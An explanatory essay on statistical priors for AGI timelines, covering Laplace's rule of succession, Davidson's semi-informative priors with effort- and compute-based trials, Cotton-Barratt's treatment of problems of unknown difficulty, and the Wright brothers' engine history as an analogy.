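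The Lindy effect, as Nassim Taleb popularised it, is that the longer a book or an idea has survived, the longer we should expect it to keep surviving. This is true if lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting t more years after T years is (T/(T + t)) raised to some power. If the power is 1, the chance of ending within t years is again t/(T + t).

Only data on comparable cases can show whether lifetimes follow a power law and, if so, what the power is. After 70 years of failure, a power of 2 gives a 75 per cent chance of success in the next 70, and a power of one half gives 29 per cent. Old books are no guide to which power to use for an unsolved research problem.

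### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster replace the 50 per cent with another first-trial probability, written 1/N, which is the chance of success in the first trial. The forecaster also chooses the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how firmly they hold that first estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

An imaginary record with v successes in vN observations has a success rate of 1/N. Adding n real failures gives v successes in vN + n observations. Dividing through by v, the chance of success next is

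1/(N + n/v)

N represents how hard the goal looked at the start, and the failures add n/v to it. The prior over the unknown chance belongs to the beta family of curves, which includes Laplace's flat line. The number of virtual successes, v, need not be a whole number.

With one virtual success, the chance next is simply 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure as before, the chance of success within m trials after n failures is

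m/(N + n + m − 1)

This also deals with the choice between yearly and monthly trials, if the forecaster sets N from her estimate of the chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose she gives the first 20 years of work a 10 per cent chance of success. N is then 181 for yearly trials and 2,161 for monthly trials. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2 per cent chance of success in the next 16 years.

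### What 64 years of failure change

The formula lets us separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the prior. The table gives the chance of success within 16 years for a goal that nobody has yet attempted and for the same goal after 64 years of failure. All the figures assume one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Within 16 years, no failures yet | Within 16 years, after 64 failures | Median further wait, after 64 failures |
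|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 65 years |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 163 years |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 363 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1,063 years |

Past failure drastically lowers the optimist's forecast in the first row but barely changes the sceptic's in the last. Davidson's own range for AGI, treating each calendar year as a trial, is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, based on rough comparisons with other technologies and with mathematical conjectures. This gives a 1.5 to 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a best guess of about 4 per cent.

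With one virtual success, every failed year adds exactly one year to the median further wait, however hard the goal looked at the start. Someone who started with a 1/100 chance of success per year and has seen 64 failed years now holds the same beliefs as someone who starts today at 1/164, and both will update them in the same way. Those 64 years matter more when the goal first looked easy, since they raise a median wait of one year to 65 but a median of 299 years only to 363.

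The failures therefore mainly limit how high the estimate can go. After 64 failures, any N of 2 or more gives at most about a 20 per cent chance of success in the next 16 years. Forecasters who keep one virtual success and yearly trials need other evidence to justify a higher estimate, such as signs of progress or a faster pace of work.

There is no matching argument for very low forecasts. Someone who now gives a 1 per cent chance over 16 years must have an N of about 1,520, which means the chance was already 1.04 per cent before the first attempt. The 64 years of failure have lowered it by only 0.04 of a percentage point. A forecast of 5 per cent implies an N of about 240 and a starting figure of 6.25 per cent, so even here most of the doubt was present before the first attempt. A very low forecast may still be right, but defending it requires a reason for the low starting figure other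 than the failures.

### How firmly to hold the first estimate

These results assume one virtual success. With fewer, the estimate falls faster. After fifty failures, an initial estimate of 1/100 falls to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with a tenth of one.

Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, on intuitive grounds. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, fifty years of failure are more likely than not, so he thinks a fall to 1/600 is an overreaction. It would be reasonable only for someone who had known from the start that the goal was either very easy or very hard. But a hundred years of failure would be somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 37 per cent. With ten virtual successes, those hundred years would lower the estimate only to 1/110, which makes sense for someone with many closely similar cases to go by. Davidson sees no such cases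 for AGI.

His figures for the chance of AGI by 2036 show where the choice matters:

| Virtual successes | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Within his preferred range the differences are small, and they shrink further if the forecaster starts from the chance of success over a longer period. Suppose she thinks there was about an even chance of success in the first hundred years. That implies a first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success and nearer 1/50 with half a virtual success, which give forecasts for 2036 of 8.9 and 8.0 per cent respectively. The choice matters more over longer periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving from one virtual success to half lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33 to 23 per cent. When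 failures have gone on much longer than expected, the median further wait with half a virtual success is about three times the time already spent, while under Laplace's rule it equals the time already spent.

The 1/100 column also shows an exception to the claim that failure is weak evidence. With a tenth of a virtual success, the chance of success within 16 years fell from about 9 per cent before any attempts to 2 per cent after 64 failures. So failure should greatly lower the estimate of a forecaster who thinks the goal will prove either quick or nearly hopeless, even if that estimate starts fairly low.

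Uncertainty about N has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Before any attempts, she puts the chance of success within 16 years at 26 per cent, most of it due to the 1/10 estimate. After 64 years of failure, the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to 7 per cent, and the weight on 1/1,000 rises to 56 per cent. Her chance for the next 16 years falls to 5.4 per cent. If she had updated each of the three estimates but kept their weights equal, it would have been 9.5 per cent.

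Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, but then found that not revising them leads to contradictions. For example, a button might either never make a sound or make one on half of all presses, with even odds between the two. Someone who never revises those odds gives each press a 25 per cent chance of a sound, and so gives three presses a 58 per cent chance of at least one. But they also believe there is only a 50 per cent chance that the button can make a sound at all.

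The same method can include a probability that the goal is impossible. If Davidson puts 20 per cent on this in 1956, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures raise it only to 23 per cent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2 per cent instead of 4.2 per cent. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures raise the chance of impossibility to 67 per cent. Davidson finds such a large shift implausible and counts it as a reason against using such a high first-trial probability. But it is also fair to conclude that anyone who expected quick success in 1956, and allowed that the goal might be impossible, should have become very doubtful by 2020.

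### Is there a first trial?

The reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* who denied that research has a clear-cut first trial also denied that such a trial could have a sensible probability, or one relevant to later trials. The reader called this part of the model useless, but accepted another part as reasonable at its level of abstraction.

In the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson answers a related worry by saying that the forecaster should choose the length of a trial and the first trial's probability of success together. The first trial is then mostly a bookkeeping device. His central estimate depends on the claim that a serious field had about a 25 per cent chance of reaching AGI within its first hundred years, which one can dispute without taking any view on what happened in 1956. Davidson adds that a forecaster can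 drop the trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over the total time required.

This answers the complaint about units well, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody could have given a sensible figure for the first century either. Davidson concedes that his choice of comparisons is subjective and that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

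Another worry is that the method would give respectable odds to almost anything. It might seem, for example, to give the philosopher's stone or the coming of the Messiah a fair chance within a few decades. Davidson replies that such cases call for different inputs, because no serious scientific field is working towards them, people have sought them for far longer, and impossibility deserves much more weight. That is reasonable, but it means that avoiding absurd forecasts depends on the forecaster's judgement in choosing the inputs, not on the formula.

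### When the chance is not constant

The framework also gives each trial the same chance of success, although AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic. He suggests starting the count later or replacing the single goal with several.

In his conjunctive model, success requires several independent achievements, in any order, and each follows the formula above. The chance of completing them all is the product of their separate chances. If there are two, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of completing both within a hundred years is about 25 per cent, the same as for a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/300. But the two-part goal has only a 1.9 per cent chance of success in the first 16 years, and this rises later. After 64 years without full success, its chance in the next 16 is 5.4 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent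 for the single goal.

In this case, the chance of success soon has nearly tripled over 64 years of failure. The failures are still evidence that each part is hard, but the passage of time has had a stronger effect in the other direction, because one of the parts may well be finished by now. With a hundred parts and the same 25 per cent chance of success in the first century, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 6.9 per cent.

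Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps one after another, at most one per trial. The yearly chance of success stays low for longer than in the simple model and then rises higher. With ten steps, it overtakes the simple model's after about fifty years. From then on the two differ by at most a factor of two, if both models give the same chance of success within the first century. Davidson concludes that assuming a constant chance does little harm after several decades, though he calls his argument inconclusive and tried only a few kinds of sequence.

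The models agree only when the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. If the forecaster knows that both parts of the two-part goal are still missing after 64 years, the chance of completing them within 16 more is 8.9 per cent of 8.9 per cent, or 0.8 per cent. This is about a seventh of the chance for a forecaster who knows only that the whole goal is unfinished. Davidson's own example has three parts missing and uses Laplace's generous 1/2 for each. The chance of success is still only 0.8 per cent by 2036, but it rises to 22 per cent by 2120.

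This gives sceptics a better argument than the length of the record alone. A list of separate things that people have long tried and failed to do can justify a very low forecast for the near future, even if each looked easy on its own. But the model assumes that success on one problem carries no information about the others, even if researchers had solved 997 of a thousand and only three remained. In practice, achievements in one field tend to share methods and tools, so a breakthrough on one problem often brings others closer.

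### Near-term estimates

The framework uses only elapsed effort and the fact of failure, so it can assign probability to years that better-informed people would rule out. Davidson, writing in 2021, thought that the AI systems of the time were clearly not about to become AGI, and that his near-term figures were therefore too high. He corrects for this by counting the ruled-out years as failures in advance. If a forecaster in 2021 is sure that nothing will happen before the end of 2025, the central calendar-year estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent. Nearly all of the fall comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen, and very little comes from the five extra failures.

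Davidson's overall estimate of 8 per cent also draws on trials measured in research work and computing power. It falls to about 4 per cent if the forecaster rules out AGI through the end of 2028, while Laplace's rule would still give 10 per cent.

The framework is of little use when better evidence is available, such as Apple's announced date for the next iPhone or a record of similar projects that always took about the same time. In such cases the chance of success can rise steadily as the expected date approaches. Davidson argues that this pattern would be unreasonable for AGI, because it would mean growing more confident each year even after five centuries of failure.

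### A single number for deep uncertainty

Davidson invited academics to review his work before publication. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that less than ideal mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions, which makes them hard for readers to find. In Davidson's framework, the most important assumption to find is N, because changing it can change the forecast by a factor of ten or more, even with the same formula.

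The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that a draft estimate of 7.3 per cent was too precise. They thought the question was too vague and the inputs too subjective to support a decimal place, and they wanted a wider range. The published version gives about 8 per cent, with plausible alternatives from 1 to 18 per cent, and in it Davidson says that nothing beyond one significant figure is meaningful.

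The computer scientist Joseph Halpern considered it the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but he wouldn't have bet money on the conclusions. He doubted that anyone could list all the relevant factors, such as a government turning against AI research, and he thought each breakthrough would require new inputs. He also objected that a single probability cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin of unknown bias.

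Virtual successes partly meet the objection about coins. A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both start with a 1 in 2 chance of heads. After ten tails in a row, the fair coin's chance is unchanged, while Laplace's rule puts the other coin's at 1 in 12. But a headline figure such as 8 per cent doesn't show this difference. Halpern's main concern was that Davidson had not considered how people should use such estimates to make decisions. Halpern thought a good decision rule would take account of how little confidence the estimates deserve. He would keep a set of weighted probability distributions and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, adjusted for the weights.

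Halpern's rule can lead to a different choice than averaging does. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, and that not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far off under four of five equally weighted distributions and near under the fifth. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, so a decision-maker who goes by the average will not invest. But her greatest possible regret is 1 if she invests and 2 if she does not, so under Halpern's rule she invests.

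## Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's central estimate with yearly trials is a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. It gives the failures of 1957 and 2019 equal weight, although far more people worked on AI in 2019. Counting effort instead of years gives the early decades less weight and the next few years more. In a fast-growing field, this usually raises the estimated chance of success soon, by an amount that depends on how much each further doubling of effort counts.

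### How much of the effort is recent

Suppose the effort spent on a goal each year has grown at a steady rate g for a long time. Both the yearly effort and the cumulative total were then smaller t years ago than today by a factor of exp(−gt). The share of all effort that fell in the last t years is therefore

1 − exp(−gt)

| Yearly effort doubles every | Share of all effort made in the last 10 years | Effort in the next 10 years, compared with all effort so far |
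|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 97% | 31 times as much |
| 5 years | 75% | 3 times as much |
| 20 years | 29% | 0.4 times as much |

If effort doubles every five years, the first half of a 70-year record contains less than 1 per cent of the work, and researchers will do as much in the next five years as in the previous seventy. If effort doubles every twenty years, the first half contains nearly a quarter of the work, so counting years is a better guide to how much has been done.

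Counting calendar years can also make a goal look too promising. If interest fades and yearly effort halves every five years, all future work on the goal will add up to about seven years of work at the present level.

AI is growing fast, but nobody has a good count of its researchers. Davidson found estimates of the field's growth ranging from 3 to 21 per cent a year, based on publications, conference attendance and surveys of the workforce. He prefers about 11 per cent, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 over twenty years. At that rate, about two-thirds of all AI research up to 2020 was done after 2010.

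### Even odds at every doubling

The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule can be applied to effort instead of time. If E units of work have failed, it gives a chance of F/(E + F) that the next F units will succeed. Doubling the total effort means F equals E, so each doubling has a 50 per cent chance of success.

If effort grows at a steady rate g, the chance of success within the next t years is then 1 − exp(−gt), which equals the share of all past effort made in the last t years. If effort doubles every five years, the chance of success in the next ten is 75 per cent. After another ten years of failure, or another thousand, the chance for the following ten would still be 75 per cent, because the formula does not depend on the length of the record.

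One way to test the rule is to apply it to past research. If AI research grew by 11 per cent a year from 1956 to 2020, the cumulative total doubled between nine and ten times. The rule gives even odds of success during each doubling, so it would have implied about a 1 in 800 chance of no success by 2020.

One goal's failures are strong evidence against using the rule for that goal, though they can't show that the rule is wrong for research in general. Suppose a forecaster starts out 90 per cent sure that each doubling has a 50 per cent chance of success, and gives the other 10 per cent to the view that each has a 5 per cent chance. After ten failed doublings, she should be only about 1.5 per cent sure of the 50 per cent figure. Her estimate of the chance that the next doubling succeeds should be about 6 per cent.

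The rule's estimate stays so high because it gives every unit of work equal weight. Half of all the units belong to the latest doubling, so the failure of the earlier ones hardly affects the estimate. Treating each doubling as one trial avoids this, and Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 12 chance of success in the next doubling after ten have failed. But it still gives the first doubling an even chance, when a handful of people had barely begun, so a sceptical forecaster also needs a lower first-trial probability. If that is 1 in 20, the chance after ten failures is 1 in 30.

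### An upper limit on difficulty

All these estimates stay the same or fall as failures accumulate, unless the forecaster can put an upper limit on the effort required, in which case they rise.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, studied problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten, such as economical fusion power and Goldbach's conjecture in mathematics. He assumes that people solve each problem once they have spent a certain amount of resources, D. He suggests a rough definition of deep uncertainty, in which the chance that D lies between X and 10X is at most 30 per cent for any value of X.

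For such problems he proposes a simple approximation, in which D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. Before work starts, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If y is 1,024 times x, there are ten doublings between them, each with a 1 in 10 chance of containing the threshold. After six doublings without success, four are left, and the next has a 1 in 4 chance. The table compares this with the other assumptions.

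| Doublings failed so far | Time-invariant rule | Laplace's rule, one trial per doubling | First-trial probability of 1/20 | Evenly spread over ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 6 | 50% | 13% | 3.8% | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | 9% | 3.4% | 100% |

The last column is the desk-search problem with doublings in place of drawers, and it assumes that success is certain within ten doublings. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the goal is impossible or lies beyond that limit, the chance of success in the next doubling is 15 per cent after six failures and 29 per cent after nine. If success is instead certain within twenty doublings, six failures raise the chance only from 5 to 7 per cent. Anyone who argues in this way that past failures have brought success closer therefore has to defend the upper limit.

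The chance of success per year can fall even while the chance per doubling of effort rises. In the ten-doubling example, the seventh doubling is 2.5 times as likely to succeed as the first but takes 64 times as much work, so each unit of work is about 26 times less likely to bring success. Cotton-Barratt's formula for the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds after z units have failed is 1/(z × ln(y/z)). This chance falls until total effort reaches about 37 per cent of the upper limit, y. Until then, a field whose yearly effort stays flat has a lower chance of success each year.

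For a forecaster with no idea of a problem's scale, Cotton-Barratt considers a Pareto distribution of difficulty. Under this distribution, the chance that one more unit of effort brings success is α/z, where z is the effort already spent and α is the distribution's power. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulties should be expected to follow this distribution. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of solved problems, but thinks people may find it easier to judge an upper limit.

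Some knowledge of the task can rule out an even spread of probability. If a project needs 1,000 units of routine work as well as a discovery of unknown difficulty, it can't finish in fewer than 1,000 units. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, much of the probability should lie near that figure. Like Davidson's framework, the formula also overstates the chance of immediate success. Cotton-Barratt notes that nobody expects another $100 to solve fusion today.

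Cotton-Barratt's argument about whole research fields gives some support to treating doublings alike. He imagines a field with many problems whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude and has little connection with their value. About as many problems then take 100 to 200 units of work as take 200 to 400, so each doubling of work brings roughly the same benefit. He tested this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, and divided the work equally among the unsolved ones. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return on further work fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas equal gains per doubling would imply a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The approximation is worst near the beginning and end of a field. It also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, so it describes general progress better than the achievement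 of one large goal.

### Why Davidson counts percentage increases

Davidson's preferred unit of research is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far. He derives it from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if existing technology makes researchers more productive, and negative if they become less productive as they use up the easier ideas.

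In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. If φ were 1, the extra researchers would have made that rate rise, so Jones argues that φ is below 1. Dividing the equation by A^φ and adding up over time then gives

A = k × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

Here R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is a constant. Each 1 per cent increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage, however large R already is. For example, if φ is 0.5, A rises by 2.01 per cent.

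Davidson then assumes, as a matter of judgement, that each 1 per cent improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He could instead have given the same chance to each equal absolute increase in A, but successive 1 per cent improvements would then be increasingly likely to produce AGI, and he sees no sign that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in this way.

He also rejects treating each researcher-year as a trial. Laplace's rule then gives a 71 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20 per cent when each trial is a calendar year. In a growing field, the rule would give the same chance of success in the next year even after a thousand years of failure. Giving every doubling even odds has the same fault.

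To choose a first-trial probability, Davidson asks how fast he would have expected a research field to grow. He uses 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, its forecast would be the same as with calendar years. At 11 per cent, each year adds about two and a half times as many trials as a typical year. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With his central first-trial probability of 1 in 300 per typical year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

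40 / (300 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8 per cent

Faster growth in effort means more past failures as well as more future opportunities, so multiplying the number of trials by two and a half only doubles the calendar-year forecast. The estimate is 3.2 per cent with growth of 3 per cent, and 11 per cent with growth of 21 per cent.

The central estimate also depends on how fast other fields grow. If a typical field grows by 8.6 per cent a year, the estimate falls from 8 to about 5 per cent. The adjustment is made because AI has grown unusually fast, and a forecaster whose first-trial probability already allows for fast growth would otherwise count it twice.

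### Computing power as effort

Davidson's third type of trial is a 1 per cent increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He would have preferred to measure all the computing used in AI research, but that is harder. *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* points out that this choice assumes that more computing is a key driver of progress.

Davidson has to decide how much a doubling of computing is worth compared with a doubling of research. OpenAI found that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given level of image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time. He therefore counts one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computing, although he notes that research may contribute in other ways.

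The count starts with the amount of computing that one dollar could buy in 1956. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million, used about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is almost 59 doublings from that starting point. Davidson assumes that the price of computing will fall by a factor of 100 by 2036. If spending on the largest system rises to $100 million, that adds 11 doublings and gives a 7 per cent chance of AGI. If spending rises to $100 billion, it adds 21 doublings and gives a 13 per cent chance.

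These figures average about 10 per cent. Davidson's central estimate for computing trials is 15 per cent because it also includes estimates based on the computing done by brains and by evolution. Half the weight in the final average goes to versions that start counting only shortly before GPT-3 and so leave out most of the earlier failures. The differences between the three central estimates of 4, 8 and 15 per cent therefore don't come only from changing the unit.

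| One trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The computing used to train AI has since grown much faster than in Davidson's lower scenario. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 took, or nearly eleven doublings in five years. The lower scenario had eleven doublings in sixteen years, and the higher one had 21.

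If no system so far counts as AGI, those extra doublings are also extra failures. In the version of Davidson's model that starts in 1956, they reduce the chance for the next doubling from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 160. He also tried spreading most of the probability evenly between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, and there the same failures raise the chance for the next tenfold increase from about 4.5 to 5.2 per cent. In both versions, the speed of future growth matters more than the failures since GPT-3. The model that starts in 1956 gives a yearly chance of about 1.2 per cent at two doublings a year and about 0.4 per cent at the pace of Davidson's lower scenario.

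### The years before 1956

Someone could argue that the record of failure should begin long before 1956, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. If Davidson starts the record in 5000 BC and counts every year equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 0.2 per cent, even with a first-trial probability of 1 in 50.

But a year in the Bronze Age contained much less technological progress than a year in the late twentieth century. Davidson tries three ways of weighting the years, and sets the average weight for 1956 to 2020 at one:

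| Weight for each year | Trials between 5000 BC and 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 168 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| World economic growth | 220 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Growth in French income per person | 139 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| No trials before 1956 | 0 | 8.9% | 4.2% |

Nearly 7,000 years therefore count for about as much as one or two modern centuries. Including them lowers the estimates, but by less than half in most cases. The French figures are a proxy for technological progress at the frontier, and Davidson thinks they understate it in ancient times, when better technology often led to larger populations instead of making people richer.

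All three weights measure general activity or progress, and hardly any of that activity was an attempt to build a thinking machine. If we count researcher-years or computing instead, the early period counts for almost nothing, because there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940.

### Duplicated work and other goals

Two researchers who try the same idea at the same time may achieve little more than one. Jones's model can allow for this by raising L, the number of researchers, to a power below 1, so that doubling L less than doubles their output. Davidson says that this changes none of his results, because it slows AI and the typical field in the same proportion. Stronger diminishing returns over time, represented by a lower φ, also leave the results unchanged, because they make every 1 per cent of extra research less productive by the same amount at each stage.

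His reply doesn't cover a field where researchers duplicate each other's work unusually often. If effective effort in AI grows only as the square root of the number of researchers, while other fields have no such loss, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 5 per cent instead of 8. AI research could plausibly have this problem if most new researchers join whichever approach is already popular.

Another objection is that most AI researchers were never trying to build AGI. They worked on speech recognition, translation or routing delivery lorries. This is a serious problem for an absolute count such as Brooks's million person-years, but it matters less for percentage growth. If a tenth of the field had aimed at AGI throughout, the total would be ten times smaller but would have doubled just as often.

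A change in the share of researchers aiming at AGI does matter. If it rose from 1 to 10 per cent, that alone doubled the yearly effort on AGI more than three times, in addition to the growth of the field. More of the relevant work is then recent, and fewer of the early failures were serious attempts.

Work on other goals can also help by accident. The graphics chips that made large neural networks practical came from the video game industry, which no count of AI researchers would include. Counting only deliberate work on a goal may miss the effort that matters most, but counting everything useful would mean including much of modern industry. Using both researchers and computing is a reasonable compromise, though neither directly measures attempts to build AGI.

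### When effort stops growing

Success in the next few years is less likely if effort stops growing, even if nobody stops working. If the number of AI researchers had grown by 11 per cent a year until 2020 and then stayed constant, doubling the total research done so far would have taken almost ten years. The next two doublings would have taken another 19 and 38 years. Davidson's estimate for 2036 would have been about 5 per cent instead of 8.

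The difference between counting effort and counting calendar years becomes large in the long run. In one of Davidson's examples, the number of researchers grows at the typical 4.3 per cent a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after 10,000 years of effort is 51 per cent when trials are measured by effort, compared with 3 per cent when each trial is a calendar year.

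Computing trials can slow even more sharply, because only new records count. If nobody trains a larger system, no trials occur, however many systems of the existing size people build. Davidson assumes that after 2036, spending on the largest system stays constant while the price of computing halves every two and a half years. This gives 0.4 doublings a year, about a fifth of the recent rate.

The main reason to expect a slowdown is that spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Davidson's higher scenario has a single system costing $100 billion, and another tenfold increase would bring that to nearly 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. Benjamin Todd argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that limits on money, electricity, chips and skilled people will make the recent pace hard to sustain much beyond 2030. He concluded that AI will either become transformative by about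 then or improve more slowly afterwards.

Davidson's model supports part of this argument. Suppose the largest training run doubles every six months from 2025 to 2030, and then every two and a half years until 2045. The version of his model that starts in 1956 gives about a 6 per cent chance of AGI in the first five years and, if it hasn't arrived by then, about 3 per cent in the next fifteen. So the yearly chance is much higher before the slowdown than after it. But AGI by 2030 is still unlikely in this model, and a forecaster who expects it by then needs evidence from the AI systems themselves.

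Slower growth in the largest system also doesn't necessarily slow all the work. Researchers can find methods that need less computing, as they did for image recognition. If AI systems take over some of the research, effort can also grow without more people.

Future effort also depends on how hard the goal is. Davidson notes that spending of $100 billion is plausible only if earlier investments produce useful results. In the models of competing firms, companies cut their spending as they become more pessimistic. If AGI is far off and cheaper systems disappoint investors, the doublings in the higher scenario may never happen. A forecaster who assumes rapid growth in effort is therefore also assuming some success along the way.

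## Attempts made before the necessary ingredients existed

If we count effort instead of years, we still assume that every attempt had some chance of success. Some had none, because they needed an engine, a material or a computer that didn't exist yet. These attempts would have failed whether the rest of the problem was easy or hard, so by Bayes' rule their failure doesn't change the odds that the rest is easy.

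In the earlier example, a goal is equally likely to be easy, with a 50 per cent chance of success per decade, or hard, with a 2 per cent chance. If seven decades pass without success, and success was possible throughout, the probability that the goal is easy falls to about 1 per cent, and the chance of success in the eighth decade is 2.4 per cent. If a necessary ingredient did not arrive until the end of the fifth decade, only the last two decades count as evidence. The probability that the goal is easy is then 21 per cent, and the chance of success in the eighth decade is 12 per cent.

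A forecaster who is unsure whether the ingredient was missing can still allow for the possibility. If they think there is an even chance that it was missing for the first five decades, and know that it has been available since, they should put the chance of success in the eighth decade at about 8 per cent.

While a necessary ingredient is missing, the next attempt cannot succeed, however easy the rest of the problem is. The forecast then depends on when the ingredient will arrive, and past failures are little help in predicting that.

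The usual example is powered flight. The missing engine explains part of its history, but less than people often suppose.

### How light an engine had to be

In 1868 the Aeronautical Society in London awarded John Stringfellow a £100 prize for a steam engine. It weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced slightly more than one horsepower, according to Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (1869). Most engines of the period were far heavier for their power. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing a September 1901 lecture by Wilbur Wright that was printed as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, recalled that engineers who looked into flight had soon decided that the main obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor.

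| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Weight of 12 horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Stringfellow's steam engine, 1868, without water or fuel | 12 | 144 lb |
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | 2,400 lb |
| Lightest marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 720 lb |
| Light steam engines, 1901 | 10 | 120 lb |
| Light gas engines, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 | 150 to 180 lb |
| The Wright brothers' petrol engine, 1903 | 15 | 180 lb |

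The aeroplane that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in December 1903 had 12 horsepower and carried 62.5 pounds per horsepower, according to *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications*, or 750 pounds in total. A marine engine of 1886 with the same power would have weighed 720 pounds, leaving 30 for the wings, propellers and pilot. Even the Wrights' design could not have flown with such an engine, so we can learn very little from failures before the late 1880s about how hard the rest of the problem was.

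Stringfellow's engine is an awkward exception, since its stated power-to-weight ratio matched that of the Wrights' engine 35 years later. But its power was calculated from the piston size, steam pressure and speed, and its stated weight left out the water it needed to run. One horsepower was also far too little to lift a person, and nobody knows whether Stringfellow could have built an engine twelve times as powerful with the same power-to-weight ratio.

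If steam engines became lighter at a steady rate between Chanute's two dates, they reached the Wrights' later limit of 25 pounds per horsepower in about 1893. Orville Wright recalled in *Flying* (1913) that in 1902 the brothers had asked motor builders for an eight-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds. Most of the firms said they were too busy, so the brothers and their mechanic built one themselves. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), concludes that the brothers had always considered the engine secondary and control the basic problem.

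### Failures with a good enough engine

Hiram Maxim, a wealthy inventor, spent $100,000 on a steam-powered machine that weighed 8,000 pounds. In 1894 it reached 30 to 40 miles an hour and lifted itself off the ground. Wright said in his 1901 lecture that the machine had failed because nobody could balance or steer it, and that every flying machine still had this problem. Once someone solved it, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived.

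Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, worked on balance first and flew without an engine. He jumped from hills with a pair of fixed wings and steered by shifting his body. He made some 2,000 glides, a few of them longer than 1,000 feet, before a fall killed him in 1896. The Wrights calculated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, about ten seconds at a time. They thought lack of practice was the main reason the problem of flight had remained unsolved. Percy Pilcher, who used much the same method in Britain, also died in a crash.

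By 1900 most of the leading experimenters had died or given up. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wright and Wright recall that the public had come to see people who worked on flight as no better than inventors of perpetual motion.

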